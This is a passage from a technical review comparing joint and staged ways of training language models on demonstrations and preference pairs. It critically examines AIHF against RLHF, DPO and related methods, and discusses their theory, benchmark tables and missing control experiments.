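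The simulation also hardly tests whether either method can find the better responses. Li and colleagues take the true rewards from a very wide bell curve, so the rewards all lie between 0.193 and 0.200, and the best response would beat the worst in only 50.2% of comparisons. The distribution the methods have to recover is therefore nearly uniform.

In language, a response's absence from the demonstrations is often informative. Nearly all of the 10^510 possible strings are missing because they are nonsense, so a method should give them almost no probability. Absence does harm when writers leave out something that raters would like, such as a style that contractors find tedious to write. Measuring how often this happens would require comparisons that include responses the SFT model rarely produces, and preference datasets that draw both responses from SFT models contain few such comparisons.

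### Theory in favour of training in stages

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives the clearest theoretical case for cloning the demonstrations first. It analyses an agent that imitates an expert, then does reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the cloned policy. The number of practice episodes the agent needs to get within ε of the best possible true reward grows as 1/ε² without demonstrations and as 1/(Nε²) with N of them. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the episodes needed by a factor of ten.

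The saving comes from the choice of β. Let ε_E be the expert's shortfall from the best possible reward, ε_RL the error of the reinforcement learning stage and K the KL divergence of the cloned policy from the expert's. The final policy's shortfall is at most

$$\varepsilon_E+\varepsilon_{RL}+\beta K$$

K shrinks as 1/N, so with more demonstrations β can grow in proportion to N without increasing the last term. The number of episodes needed to solve the regularised problem is proportional to 1/(βε), since a stronger penalty leaves less to explore. With β ∝ Nε, this becomes 1/(Nε²).

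The theory sets the penalty according to the amount of demonstration data. This is close to what the first example needed, where β = 10 brought the pipeline to 0.510. The theoretical result doesn't apply to a pipeline with β fixed at 0.1.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends the result to preferences. The cloned policy writes both responses in every pair. The agent then fits a reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and optimises it with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. The number of practice episodes needed grows at the same rate as when the true reward is known, provided that both datasets are large enough. The penalty keeps the agent near responses like those that raters compared, so the method needs no extra pessimism about the reward. As with InstructGPT, the demonstrations must come first, because the raters compare responses from the cloned policy.

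For language models the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The basic bound grows with the number of states, which for text is the number of possible partial responses. A second version depends instead on the number of known features, but assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them. The episodes saved are responses that the model generates, which require computation but no human labels. The demonstrators must also be nearly optimal already. If they always give the same response to a prompt, the required number of demonstrations is enough for cloning alone to reach the same order of error, so the preferences add nothing. The preferences help when the demonstrators vary their responses and are slightly worse than optimal.

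The result compares staged training with training without demonstrations, not with a joint estimate. It shows that staging can work well, but not whether joint estimation would work better.

It also assumes a well-behaved cloned policy. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* adds one imaginary demonstration of every action, so that none has a probability of zero. In the simulation with 50 responses, this would give each missing response a probability of about 0.05%, far below 2%. In robotics, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that penalising departures from commonly used kinds of cloned policy can make training slow and unstable and lead to a worse final policy. The penalty contains log(π/π0), so it becomes very large where the cloned policy π0 wrongly gives an action a probability near zero. Non-parametric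 reference policies, which do not compress the demonstrations into a fixed set of parameters, solved the problem in simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

### Why a separate reward stage can help

The sequential pipeline also separates fitting the reward from training the policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why this separation should help at all. A reward model can only lose information about the preference data, and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements.

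They start from an objective that combines the fit to the data with closeness to a reference model:

$$\min_\pi\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

They then prove that fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect. RLHF and DPO coincide when there is a reference model and the policy network can represent the optimum. These theorems do not cover the case where a later training stage erases what the model learned in an earlier one.

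In practice the two-stage version still did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO in both conditions so only the training data differed. They trained the direct version on the human preference pairs. For the two-stage version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and trained on new pairs made from the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o picked the two-stage version's summaries more often. Giving the direct version twice as many passes over its data did not close the gap. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points when they trained on smaller fractions of the preference data.

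Several experiments tested possible explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the two-stage version barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Fitting the reward to a narrower set of responses did not remove the advantage either. But separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than rewards derived from a policy, and a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summary almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

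This led them to the explanation that judging a response is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires a policy to know which way to turn in every cell. If networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, the reward model will learn a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Fitting the policy directly means searching among all policies.

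If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, the two-stage version raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. With a reward that measured word overlap with a reference summary, the two-stage version gave no improvement, since a model that has learned the reference text well enough to grade against it could also write it out. The experiments cover one task and one family of small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

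In the finite problem that Li and colleagues analyse, the policy makes a single choice from a list and the reward has one free number per response, so judging and choosing are equally complex. A separate reward should therefore bring no benefit. The analysis can show how pooling differs from multiplying, but not whether a reward network generalises better than a policy, which may matter more on real text.

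The result supports learning a separate reward, as both RLHF and the full AIHF algorithm do. It favours the sequential pipeline over the single-loss versions but not over AIHF itself. If the explanation is right, the full algorithm should clearly outperform Direct AIHF on long responses and barely outperform it on very short ones.

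## Experiments with the joint algorithm

If judging a response is easier than writing one, the full AIHF algorithm should beat its single-loss version on replies of ordinary length. Li and colleagues trained both versions at two model sizes, and the full version won clearly with the smaller model but only barely with the larger one. These experiments are weaker evidence on whether AIHF beats a well-run sequential pipeline, because the baselines differ from AIHF in several ways at once.

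### Dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model

The smaller language test used Pythia-1B and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH), in which people compared pairs of replies from an AI assistant. Li and colleagues scored the preferred replies with Beaver-7B, the public reward model from the demonstration-only experiments, and used the 10,000 highest-scoring replies as demonstrations. They used another 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons as preference pairs and the remaining prompts for reinforcement learning.

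For the sequential pipeline, the team fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, fitted a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model to the pairs and optimised the policy against it. AIHF had the same data and a reward model of the same size, but it kept updating the reward with demonstrations and freshly generated replies. Beaver-7B then scored each model's replies to test prompts:

| Method | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
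|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| Single-loss version | 0.752 | 0.798 |
| AIHF | 1.167 | 1.190 |

Beaver-7B's developers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, so differences in its scores can be converted into rough probabilities. With 5,000 preference pairs, AIHF scored 0.457 higher than RLHF, which gives a predicted probability of about 61% that a rater would prefer AIHF's reply. With 10,000 pairs, the lead was 0.294, or about 57%. The margins are moderate, though AIHF with 5,000 pairs also beat RLHF with 10,000.

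The lead is larger where preference data are scarcer, as Li and colleagues claim in their abstract. But their claim covers imbalance in either direction, and no run here had more preference pairs than demonstrations.

Doubling the number of pairs raised RLHF's score by 0.186 and AIHF's by only 0.023. The demonstrations may make up for the missing preferences, as the joint estimate is meant to let them do. Or AIHF may have been learning nearly everything from the demonstrations, so that the pairs hardly mattered. A run with no preference pairs would distinguish these explanations. Li's earlier inverse-RL experiment is close to such a run. It used 10,000 replies selected by the same judge, and it beat SFT. However, its policy had 1.4 billion parameters, so its scores can't be compared directly with those in the table.

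The single-loss result is the most surprising. Apart from the missing factor of 1/β, this version has the same exact optimum as the version with a separate reward, yet it scored about 0.4 below AIHF in both columns and below RLHF with 10,000 pairs. So the joint objective alone can't explain AIHF's lead. Of the three methods, only AIHF did well, and only AIHF has a separate reward that is trained on demonstrations. RLHF has a separate reward model and reinforcement learning but doesn't use demonstrations to train the reward, while the single-loss version includes demonstrations in its objective but has no separate reward.

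This result fits the explanation by Swamy and colleagues that a reward is easier to learn than a policy. But AIHF also keeps correcting its reward model on new replies throughout training, whereas the RLHF baseline fits its reward model only once, and this difference could explain the result equally well.

### A judge that chose the demonstrations

The experiment used Beaver-7B both to select the demonstrations and to score the results. The demonstrations therefore carry information about which replies Beaver-7B scores highly. AIHF uses that information to train the reward model, while RLHF uses it only in the SFT stage. AIHF may have made better use of the demonstrations, but the experiment measured this with the same model that selected them, so a higher score need not mean that people like the replies more.

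The selection also affects the preference pairs, which had to come from the replies that remained after the 10,000 best-scoring ones became demonstrations. RLHF's reward model was therefore never trained on comparisons that included the replies the judge rated highest.

The demonstrations here also contain preference information, because each one is the winner of a human comparison and HH includes the reply that lost. The team could have given the sequential pipeline those 10,000 comparisons as additional preference pairs. If RLHF's reward model then did as well as AIHF's, the benefit would come from the extra labels and would not require a demonstration likelihood.

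AIHF's policy also stayed closer to its starting model, π0, than RLHF's did. Li and colleagues partly credit the demonstration term. This is plausible, but π0 had already learned from the same demonstrations, so a term that pulls the policy towards them also pulls it towards π0, much as a larger β would. A frozen reward model trained on only 5,000 pairs is easy to exploit, so RLHF might have scored better with a stronger penalty or earlier stopping. A plot of score against KL divergence for several values of β would show how much of the gap between the two methods remains at the same distance from π0.

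The team also ran AIHF from a second starting point, a model fine-tuned on all of HH's preferred replies, and it again outperformed RLHF. This is a weaker robustness check than it seems, because the RLHF run started from the model fine-tuned on the 10,000 demonstrations alone. The second AIHF run therefore benefited from much more SFT data.

### Benchmarks at seven billion parameters

The larger test started from a Mistral-7B model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. It used 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,100 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The policy step was online DPO, in which the current policy writes responses, the reward model picks a better and a worse one, and the DPO loss trains the policy on that pair.

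The scores are averages over the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Model | Trained on pairs | Demonstrations used after SFT | Separate reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | No | No | No | 59.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | Yes | No | No | 61.68 |
| DPO | Yes | No | No | 63.19 |
| Direct AIHF | Yes | Yes | No | 64.29 |
| AIHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | 64.75 |

None of the five models in the table was trained with RLHF, that is, by learning a reward from preferences alone and then optimising it. Li and colleagues label Zephyr, a public chat model, as RLHF, but its developers trained it with DPO. In the version of the paper listed at NeurIPS 2024, Li and colleagues write that AIHF beat RLHF and DPO "by large margins". At this model size, the results can support that claim only for DPO.

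Zephyr's developers started from the same SFT model as the DPO baseline and also used UltraFeedback, so the two rows differ only in how the developers ran DPO, yet their scores are 1.51 points apart. AIHF leads the better of the two by 1.56 points. Careful tuning of a baseline can evidently raise its score by about as much as AIHF's whole improvement, so it would help to know whether the DPO run was tuned as much as AIHF.

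The 0.46-point lead over Direct AIHF is too small to rely on. Given the sizes of the six test sets, each average has a standard error of about half a point. Some of this error cancels when two related models answer the same questions, but differences in the evaluation set-up add more. For instance, the same SFT model scored 60.03 in the 2025 inverse-RL experiments and 59.46 here.

If the averages are taken at face value, adding demonstrations to DPO brought 1.10 points, and adding a separate reward with online training brought another 0.46. With the 1B model, by contrast, most of the gain over the single-loss version came with the separate reward model. Several things could explain the difference. Online DPO may have been a weaker policy step than PPO. The 7B model had already seen its demonstrations, although so had the 1B model. The two tests also measure different things. Five of the leaderboard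 tasks are multiple-choice tests and the sixth is school mathematics, so they mostly measure whether a model knows or can work out an answer. If a separate reward improved the style or tact of replies, the scores would barely change.

AIHF differs from the DPO baseline in two ways, since it has a separate reward and uses demonstrations. Part of its lead over DPO would probably appear without the demonstrations, because the two-stage version of DPO that Swamy and colleagues tested beat ordinary DPO with no extra human data.

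In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues extend the comparison to IPO (a relative of DPO with a different loss), SPAC, SPIN and RPO, and report that AIHF does better across the tasks. RPO is the most relevant of the four because, like Direct AIHF, it adds an SFT term to DPO, but it takes the responses for that term from the preference pairs. If Direct AIHF beat RPO with the same weight on the SFT term, that would be evidence that separate demonstrations help. Full AIHF also has its own reward model and online training, and either could explain why it does better than RPO. The tutorial again doesn't compare AIHF with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a reward learned only from preferences.

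### The smaller the weight, the better the score

The team tried three values for the weight on demonstrations, w1, in Direct AIHF. A weight of 0.01 gave an average of 63.46, 0.001 gave 63.80 and 0.0001 gave 64.28.

Weighting every example equally would have required a w1 of about 3.4. The largest value tested was 340 times smaller, and the best was 34,000 times smaller. The score rose with each tenfold cut in the influence of the demonstrations. If the two datasets were independent evidence about one reward, the best w1 should have been near 3.4.

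Some of this is justified because the UltraChat demonstrations are counted twice and a lower weight partly corrects for that, but double counting could hardly justify a factor of 34,000.

The comparison with DPO is stranger, because Direct AIHF becomes DPO when w1 is zero, and DPO scored 63.19. The average score would then have to rise by 1.09 points as w1 went from 0 to 0.0001 and fall by 0.82 as it went from 0.0001 to 0.01. At β = 0.1, a weight of 0.0001 gives a demonstration 1/500 of the influence of a preference pair at the start of training. That fraction grows later, because pairs that the policy already predicts well contribute little. But even a pair predicted with 99% confidence has a gradient factor of 0.001, ten times that of a demonstration.

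A term this small could still affect the result over thousands of steps, for example by stopping the probability of good responses from drifting down. But a difference in training settings between the two runs seems more likely, given how far apart Zephyr and the DPO baseline are. Running the Direct AIHF code with w1 = 0 and several random seeds would be an easy test. If it scores around 64, the demonstrations contributed almost nothing.

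The main result is also a little inflated, because the team seems to have chosen the weight on the same six tasks they used for the comparison. Direct AIHF's reported average, 64.29, is practically identical to its score at the best weight in the weight test.

### What the demonstrations added to the reward model

RewardBench gives more direct evidence about the reward, since it needs no policy. Zeng and colleagues compare a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone with one trained on UltraFeedback and UltraChat together. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better response higher. The "chat hard" category has pairs in which the worse response is easy to mistake for the better one. (AIHF's figure for chat follows from its average.)

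| Category | Preferences only | AIHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11 | 94.4 | −0.7 |
| Chat hard | 56.58 | 55.37 | −1.2 |
| Safety | 63.69 | 63.98 | +0.3 |
| Reasoning | 69.22 | 76.75 | +7.5 |
| Average | 71.15 | 72.63 | +1.5 |

The improvement came entirely from the reasoning category, which rose 7.5 points while the other three categories together fell slightly. The reasoning category has over 1,400 pairs of right and wrong solutions to coding and mathematics problems, so the rise is much larger than chance in the choice of test questions would produce.

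The rise also fits the earlier inverse-RL experiment, where the reward model trained on UltraChat alone was strong on reasoning but no better than chance on safety. The reward model trained on both datasets gained some of that strength on reasoning and kept the safety accuracy that came from the preferences. This is probably the best evidence in AIHF's experiments that one reward model can learn different things from demonstrations and preferences.

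The team tested ordinary reward modelling with artificial pairs added. The base model, not an updated policy, wrote all the losing responses to the UltraChat prompts, so the result is not evidence for the alternating algorithm. A developer could add such pairs within the sequential pipeline without changing anything else.

The artificial pairs also make the training set much larger. If the team used all 208,000 demonstrations, the AIHF reward model was trained on about 269,000 pairs and the other model on 61,100. The winners in the extra pairs came from a stronger model than the losers, which may be enough for a reward model to learn something about correct code. A fair comparison would add as many artificial pairs from another source to the other model's training set, such as pairs with UltraFeedback's top-rated responses as winners and samples from the base model as losers.

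Zeng and colleagues also evaluated the reward implicit in a DPO model, which averaged 51.21. That average implies only 37% accuracy on chat, far below chance, while a separate reward model trained on the same preference data reached 95%. A gap this large seems more likely to come from a fault in how the DPO model was trained or scored than from a real weakness of implicit rewards, so AIHF's 21-point lead over the DPO model is weak evidence for AIHF.

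### Robots and film reviews

The robot experiments avoid several of these problems. Li and colleagues used three tasks from the MuJoCo simulator, in which a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a two-legged walker learn to move forward. They first trained an expert on the true reward and saved copies of it at different stages. The best copies provided 10,000 demonstrations, and the poor and middling ones provided 20,000 preference pairs. The average true reward in each set was as follows:

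| Robot | Losers in pairs | Winners in pairs | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

The sequential pipeline cloned the demonstrations, fitted a reward to the preference pairs, and then improved the cloned policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. AIHF used the same algorithm but started from a random policy. It significantly outperformed the pipeline on average over three runs.

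This set-up is much closer to the theory than the language experiments. The simulator supplies the true reward, so no judge shares information with the training data. The reference policy is uniform, so the demonstrations count only once. The robots also come closer than text to the ergodicity that the convergence proof requires.

The baseline was at a disadvantage, however. Li and colleagues say that 10,000 demonstrations were too few for cloning to give a good start. The reward model then had to score behaviour better than nearly everything in its training data, since the preferred examples in the pairs earned on average only 81% to 93% of the demonstrations' reward. A reward model trained on comparisons between poor and middling runners may learn that falling over is bad but fail to tell a good runner from an excellent one. AIHF's reward model was also trained on the demonstrations, which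 showed excellent runners.

The sequential pipeline that Brown and colleagues compared with LEOPARD would be a stronger baseline than cloning, because it starts with inverse RL and so learns a reward from the expert data. Comparing AIHF with it would show whether AIHF gains from fitting both sources together or merely from using inverse RL. Inverse RL on the demonstrations alone would also be a useful baseline, because the preference pairs may add little once a reward model has been trained on expert data.

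The film-review test has a similar design. The task is to continue an IMDb review so that it sounds positive, and a public sentiment classifier serves as the true reward. The team trained a language model against the classifier with PPO on 30% of the prompts, saving a copy every 500 steps, and then used the saved copies to generate continuations for another 40%. High-scoring continuations became demonstrations, and low- and medium-scoring ones became preference pairs. The team kept the remaining 30% of the prompts for training.

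With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 pairs, AIHF improved faster than RLHF, and a version of AIHF that used DPO for the policy step improved faster than DPO. AIHF also scored higher than RLHF across several combinations of dataset sizes. Using fewer preference pairs lowered the final quality of RLHF's policy but only slowed AIHF's training.

The same pattern appeared on HH, where AIHF's score hardly changed with the number of preference pairs. In both experiments, the demonstrations seem to determine AIHF's final performance. That is useful when preferences are scarce, but it makes the lack of a demonstration-only baseline more of a problem.

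Faster improvement here means fewer policy updates, because Li and colleagues plot scores against the number of policy updates. This leaves out AIHF's additional reward updates. A comparison by total computation would be less favourable to AIHF, though its advantage in the robot experiments may well be large enough to remain.

These three experiments sort the data with the same function that later grades the policies. That function is Beaver-7B on HH, the sentiment classifier on IMDb and the true reward for the robots. The demonstrations come from the highest-scoring data and the pairs from the rest. This is a sensible way to create clean expert data, but it favours a method that treats demonstrations as evidence of high reward. Contractors' demonstrations are often good, but a trained model can sometimes write better ones. When demonstrations are mediocre, as in the Breakout experiment by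 Ibarz and colleagues, treating them this way teaches the reward model to prefer mediocre behaviour. The 7B experiment does not sort its data by the grading function, and AIHF's advantage there is the hardest to distinguish from noise.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

AIHF makes two main changes to the usual pipeline. It uses demonstrations as evidence about the reward, and it keeps updating the reward on samples from the current policy. The second change could help by itself, because it could correct errors in the reward that the policy has begun to exploit. The experiments either make both changes together or leave out the separate reward.

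Four additional runs would separate them. Each should start from the same model as AIHF and use the same number of policy updates and amount of generated text.

| Run | Winners in the reward data | Losers in the reward data | If it matches AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-only reward | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Neither change matters |
| Pooled reward, fitted once | Preferred responses and demonstrations | Rejected responses and SFT samples | Updating on fresh samples adds nothing |
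| Updates without demonstrations | Preferred responses | Rejected responses and fresh samples | Separate demonstrations add nothing |
| Demonstrations alone | Demonstrations | Fresh samples | Preference pairs add nothing |

The third run tests whether the on-policy updates account for AIHF's lead. At each step, it raises the reward of a preferred response and lowers the reward of a response the current policy has just generated for the same prompt. The reward model thus gets the same kind of correction as in AIHF, without any new human data. On HH, AIHF already comes close to this because its demonstrations are preferred replies from the same dataset, although Beaver-7B selected them. Repeating the HH experiment with randomly chosen preferred replies would show how much of the lead depends on that selection.

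Even if demonstrations proved valuable, that wouldn't establish that the shared likelihood is the right way to combine them with preferences, because almost any loss that rewards good examples might help. If the shared likelihood is right, the best weight should be close to |D|/|P| once the missing factor of 1/β is restored to the gradient, and it should change when either dataset grows or shrinks. A rule of thumb doesn't predict this. Testing the prediction requires a π0 that was not trained on the demonstrations in the joint loss, as well as weights on both sides of |D|/|P|, and the existing weight test has neither.

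The preference-only run would be the easiest to add at seven billion parameters, because Zeng and colleagues already have its reward model, the Bradley-Terry model that averaged 71.15 on RewardBench. Running online DPO against that model would supply the RLHF baseline that the 7B comparison lacks.

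## Independent comparisons of joint and staged training

Other groups have compared joint training with SFT followed by preference tuning, but mostly to test whether a model forgets what it learned from SFT during preference tuning, which is a different question from the one AIHF addresses. A model could forget even if the demonstrations and preferences were unrelated, so joint training can outperform staged training in these comparisons without any shared reward.

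### A gap that longer training does not close

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, measure a model by a weighted sum of the two average losses:

$$f_\lambda=\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}$$

The gap is the difference between a model's value of this sum and the lowest possible value. They prove that for some datasets the gap never closes, however long both stages last.

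Their proof uses a model with one adjustable number, θ, and two prompts, each with two possible responses. For the first prompt, a rater prefers one response, and the model gives it a probability of σ(−θ/2). For the second, a demonstrator provides one response, and the model gives it a probability of σ(θ/2). The two probabilities add up to one, so training on either prompt undoes training on the other. Fernando and colleagues run DPO first, which lowers θ, and then SFT, which raises it again. With equal weights, the preferred response has a probability of 92% at the joint optimum and at most 50% after a long enough SFT stage.

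That order reverses the standard pipeline, as when someone fine-tunes a finished chat model on new demonstrations. But the usual order does no better in this example. If θ starts at zero, β is 1 and both stages take the same number of equal-sized steps, DPO exactly reverses SFT and θ returns to zero. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a single pair with a single label has no finite best fit. The gap then approaches about 0.35 as the stages get longer.

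The conflict arises because one parameter controls both prompts. With a separate parameter for each, training in stages would lose nothing. The theorem shows that forgetting can happen when two tasks compete for the same parameters. How much they compete in a model with billions of parameters has to be measured. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflict in their data by matching each preference prompt with the most similar demonstration prompt. The matched prompts mostly shared sentence structure rather than meaning. Some had very different responses, which might indicate a conflict, but Fernando and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive.

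### Alternating between the two losses

One can avoid forgetting by minimising the weighted sum directly. Fernando and colleagues object that computing both losses at once takes too much memory, and propose two algorithms that use less.

At each step, ALRIGHT takes a DPO step on a preference pair with probability λ, and otherwise an SFT step on a demonstration. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses. In the simplified model, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T steps.

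MAXRIGHT measures the gap between each loss and the best value reached when training on that loss alone. It weights the two gaps by λ and 1 − λ, then takes a training step on the loss with the larger weighted gap. To save time, the practical version checks both losses only every ten steps. Checking every thousand steps made the model swing back and forth between the two objectives.

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as training in stages, whereas mixing the losses took up to 58% longer. A simpler way to solve the memory problem is to compute one gradient, then the other, and add them before updating the model.

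The main test used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to general instructions, and the preference pairs came from a version of HH. The sequential baseline ran SFT and then DPO, with four passes over the data divided between them. In the table, MMLU is accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the model's answer over the preferred response in HH.

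| Measure (%) | λ | Sequential | Mixed loss | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.25 | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU | 0.5 | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU | 0.75 | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate | 0.25 | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate | 0.5 | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate | 0.75 | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

Joint training raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points, but its gains on MMLU are much less clear. Each of Fernando and colleagues' two algorithms scores below the sequential model at one of the three settings, although they write that both consistently beat the baselines. ALRIGHT's score also varies by almost three points between settings with no obvious pattern, which is as large as its best margin. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) accordingly lists the forgetting in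 this work as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

The win rate is harder to explain away, but it may not measure how well a model learned the preferences, even though the prompts come from the preference dataset. When the same team trained Pythia-1B with SFT first, the sequential model reached a lower DPO loss than the joint ones but lost the style of the demonstrations. When a user asked what goes in a tackle box, one sequential model answered, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm," while the jointly trained models gave an orderly paragraph. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a closely related model judged the answers, so a model that kept the style of its demonstrations had an advantage.

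The stopping rule also favoured joint training. The joint runs stopped once they reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs always continued to the end. The sequential models might have kept more of their SFT style if DPO had stopped earlier.

Although Fernando and colleagues never assume a shared reward, their weighted sum is the same loss as Direct AIHF with w1 = (1 − λ)/λ. The settings in the table correspond to weights of 3, 1 and 1/3. The joint likelihood implies a weight equal to the ratio of demonstrations to pairs, which is 4 here (24,000 to 6,000), and this is the only comparison with weights near that value. Li and colleagues did best with a weight of 0.0001. Part of the discrepancy may come from the code, because many training libraries average the SFT loss over tokens instead of summing it. For a 200-token response, this makes a nominal weight of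 1 effectively 0.005.

The experiment's results are consistent with a shared reward, but the experiment can't test whether the reward is shared, because alternating between unrelated tasks such as translation and chess would prevent forgetting just as well. A test would need to measure whether the demonstrations improve predictions of held-out preferences, which Fernando and colleagues did not do.

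They also say that earlier joint methods, including AIHF, restrict the use of different datasets for the two kinds of training. This is wrong about AIHF, whose experiments at 7 billion parameters used separate datasets for demonstrations and preference pairs.

### Adding an SFT term without adding demonstrations

RPO and ORPO both take the responses for their SFT term from the preference pairs, so neither can show whether separate demonstrations help.

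Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Gemma, both already trained with SFT. The Mistral run used UltraFeedback, and the Gemma run used a mixture of about 7,000 public preference pairs. The baseline was DPO with the same starting model, data and settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added term.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
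|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| RPO against DPO (%) | | 56.0 | | 54.0 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the length-corrected share of 805 answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to GPT-4's own. The last row gives direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, also judged by GPT-4. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. Every row favours RPO, which suggests a small real benefit. But both methods are the second stage of a sequential pipeline, so the experiment compares ways to run DPO after SFT and doesn't test whether to merge the two.

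Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, remove the first stage. They observed that SFT on preferred responses also makes the rejected ones more probable, since nothing in the SFT loss penalises them. In a trial with a 350-million-parameter model on HH, both log-probabilities rose together. ORPO adds a penalty for rejected responses from the start of training.

The controlled comparison used OPT, a family of small open models, at three sizes. The baselines first had one pass of SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO or PPO. A reward model trained on the same dataset picked the winners. These are ORPO's win rates:

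| Model size | HH, against SFT then DPO (%) | HH, against SFT then PPO (%) | UltraFeedback, against SFT then DPO (%) | UltraFeedback, against SFT then PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7 | 66.1 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| 350 million | 49.4 | 79.4 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9 | 65.9 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO did worse than DPO at the smallest model size and better at the largest. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a trend with scale, but it is based on only three sizes, all small by current standards. PPO's weak results are less informative because its reward model had only 350 million parameters, while the judge had 1.3 billion. Hong and colleagues attribute PPO's odd reward distribution to instability and to the mismatch between these two models.

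Some of the larger baselines evidently failed. After SFT and DPO, Llama-2-7B produced outputs that the team could not evaluate. With Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the staged version won 0.78% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ORPO won 6.35%. Zephyr, a staged model with the same Mistral base, is a better comparison. ORPO trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2.0 against Zephyr's 10.99%, but Zephyr led 90.60% to 87.92% on the older version of the test.

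That is roughly a tie, even though Zephyr also trained on UltraChat. If UltraChat's demonstrations held much information about a reward that the preferences lacked, leaving them out should have hurt performance. The result favours a simpler pipeline and counts slightly against the idea that demonstrations are valuable extra evidence. ORPO is a mixed loss, since its two terms imply different rewards.

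### One score for both kinds of data

UFT comes closest to testing a shared reward. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UFT*, whose latest revision is from May 2026, give every response a score s between 0 and 1 and minimise

$$\Big(\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big)-s\Big)^2$$

Rated responses keep their ratings, and demonstrations get the top score of 1. One implicit reward thus has to fit both.

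The team combined 20,000 demonstrations from UltraChat with 20,000 rated responses from HelpSteer2, and trained Mistral-7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The most useful baseline runs ordinary SFT first, then applies the same squared loss to the ratings alone, a method called UNA. Each of the two leaderboard columns averages six tasks, and length is the average answer length on AlpacaEval.

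| Model | Training | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 63.17 | 29.87 | 6.33 | 8.07 | 908 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT, then UNA | 63.02 | 29.16 | 5.24 | 1.34 | 4,945 |
| Mistral-7B | UFT | 64.34 | 32.81 | 6.78 | 8.28 | 1,317 |
| Qwen 32B | SFT | 77.91 | 48.88 | 7.85 | 8.34 | 2,800 |
| Qwen 32B | SFT, then UNA | 79.58 | 51.13 | 8.57 | 13.75 | 1,328 |
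| Qwen 32B | UFT | 80.29 | 52.39 | 8.67 | 13.79 | 1,307 |

The Mistral results may overstate the case against staging, because the staged model's answers were unusually long. They were more than five times as long as the SFT model's and nearly as long as those of the untuned base model, which averaged 6,554. Models trained with DPO or KTO, another preference method, after SFT also gave very long answers. The second stage seems to have made the models forget when to stop. Staging doesn't always cause this kind of forgetting, since other groups run DPO after SFT on Mistral and get good chat models, such as Zephyr. A different learning rate would probably have fixed the problem.

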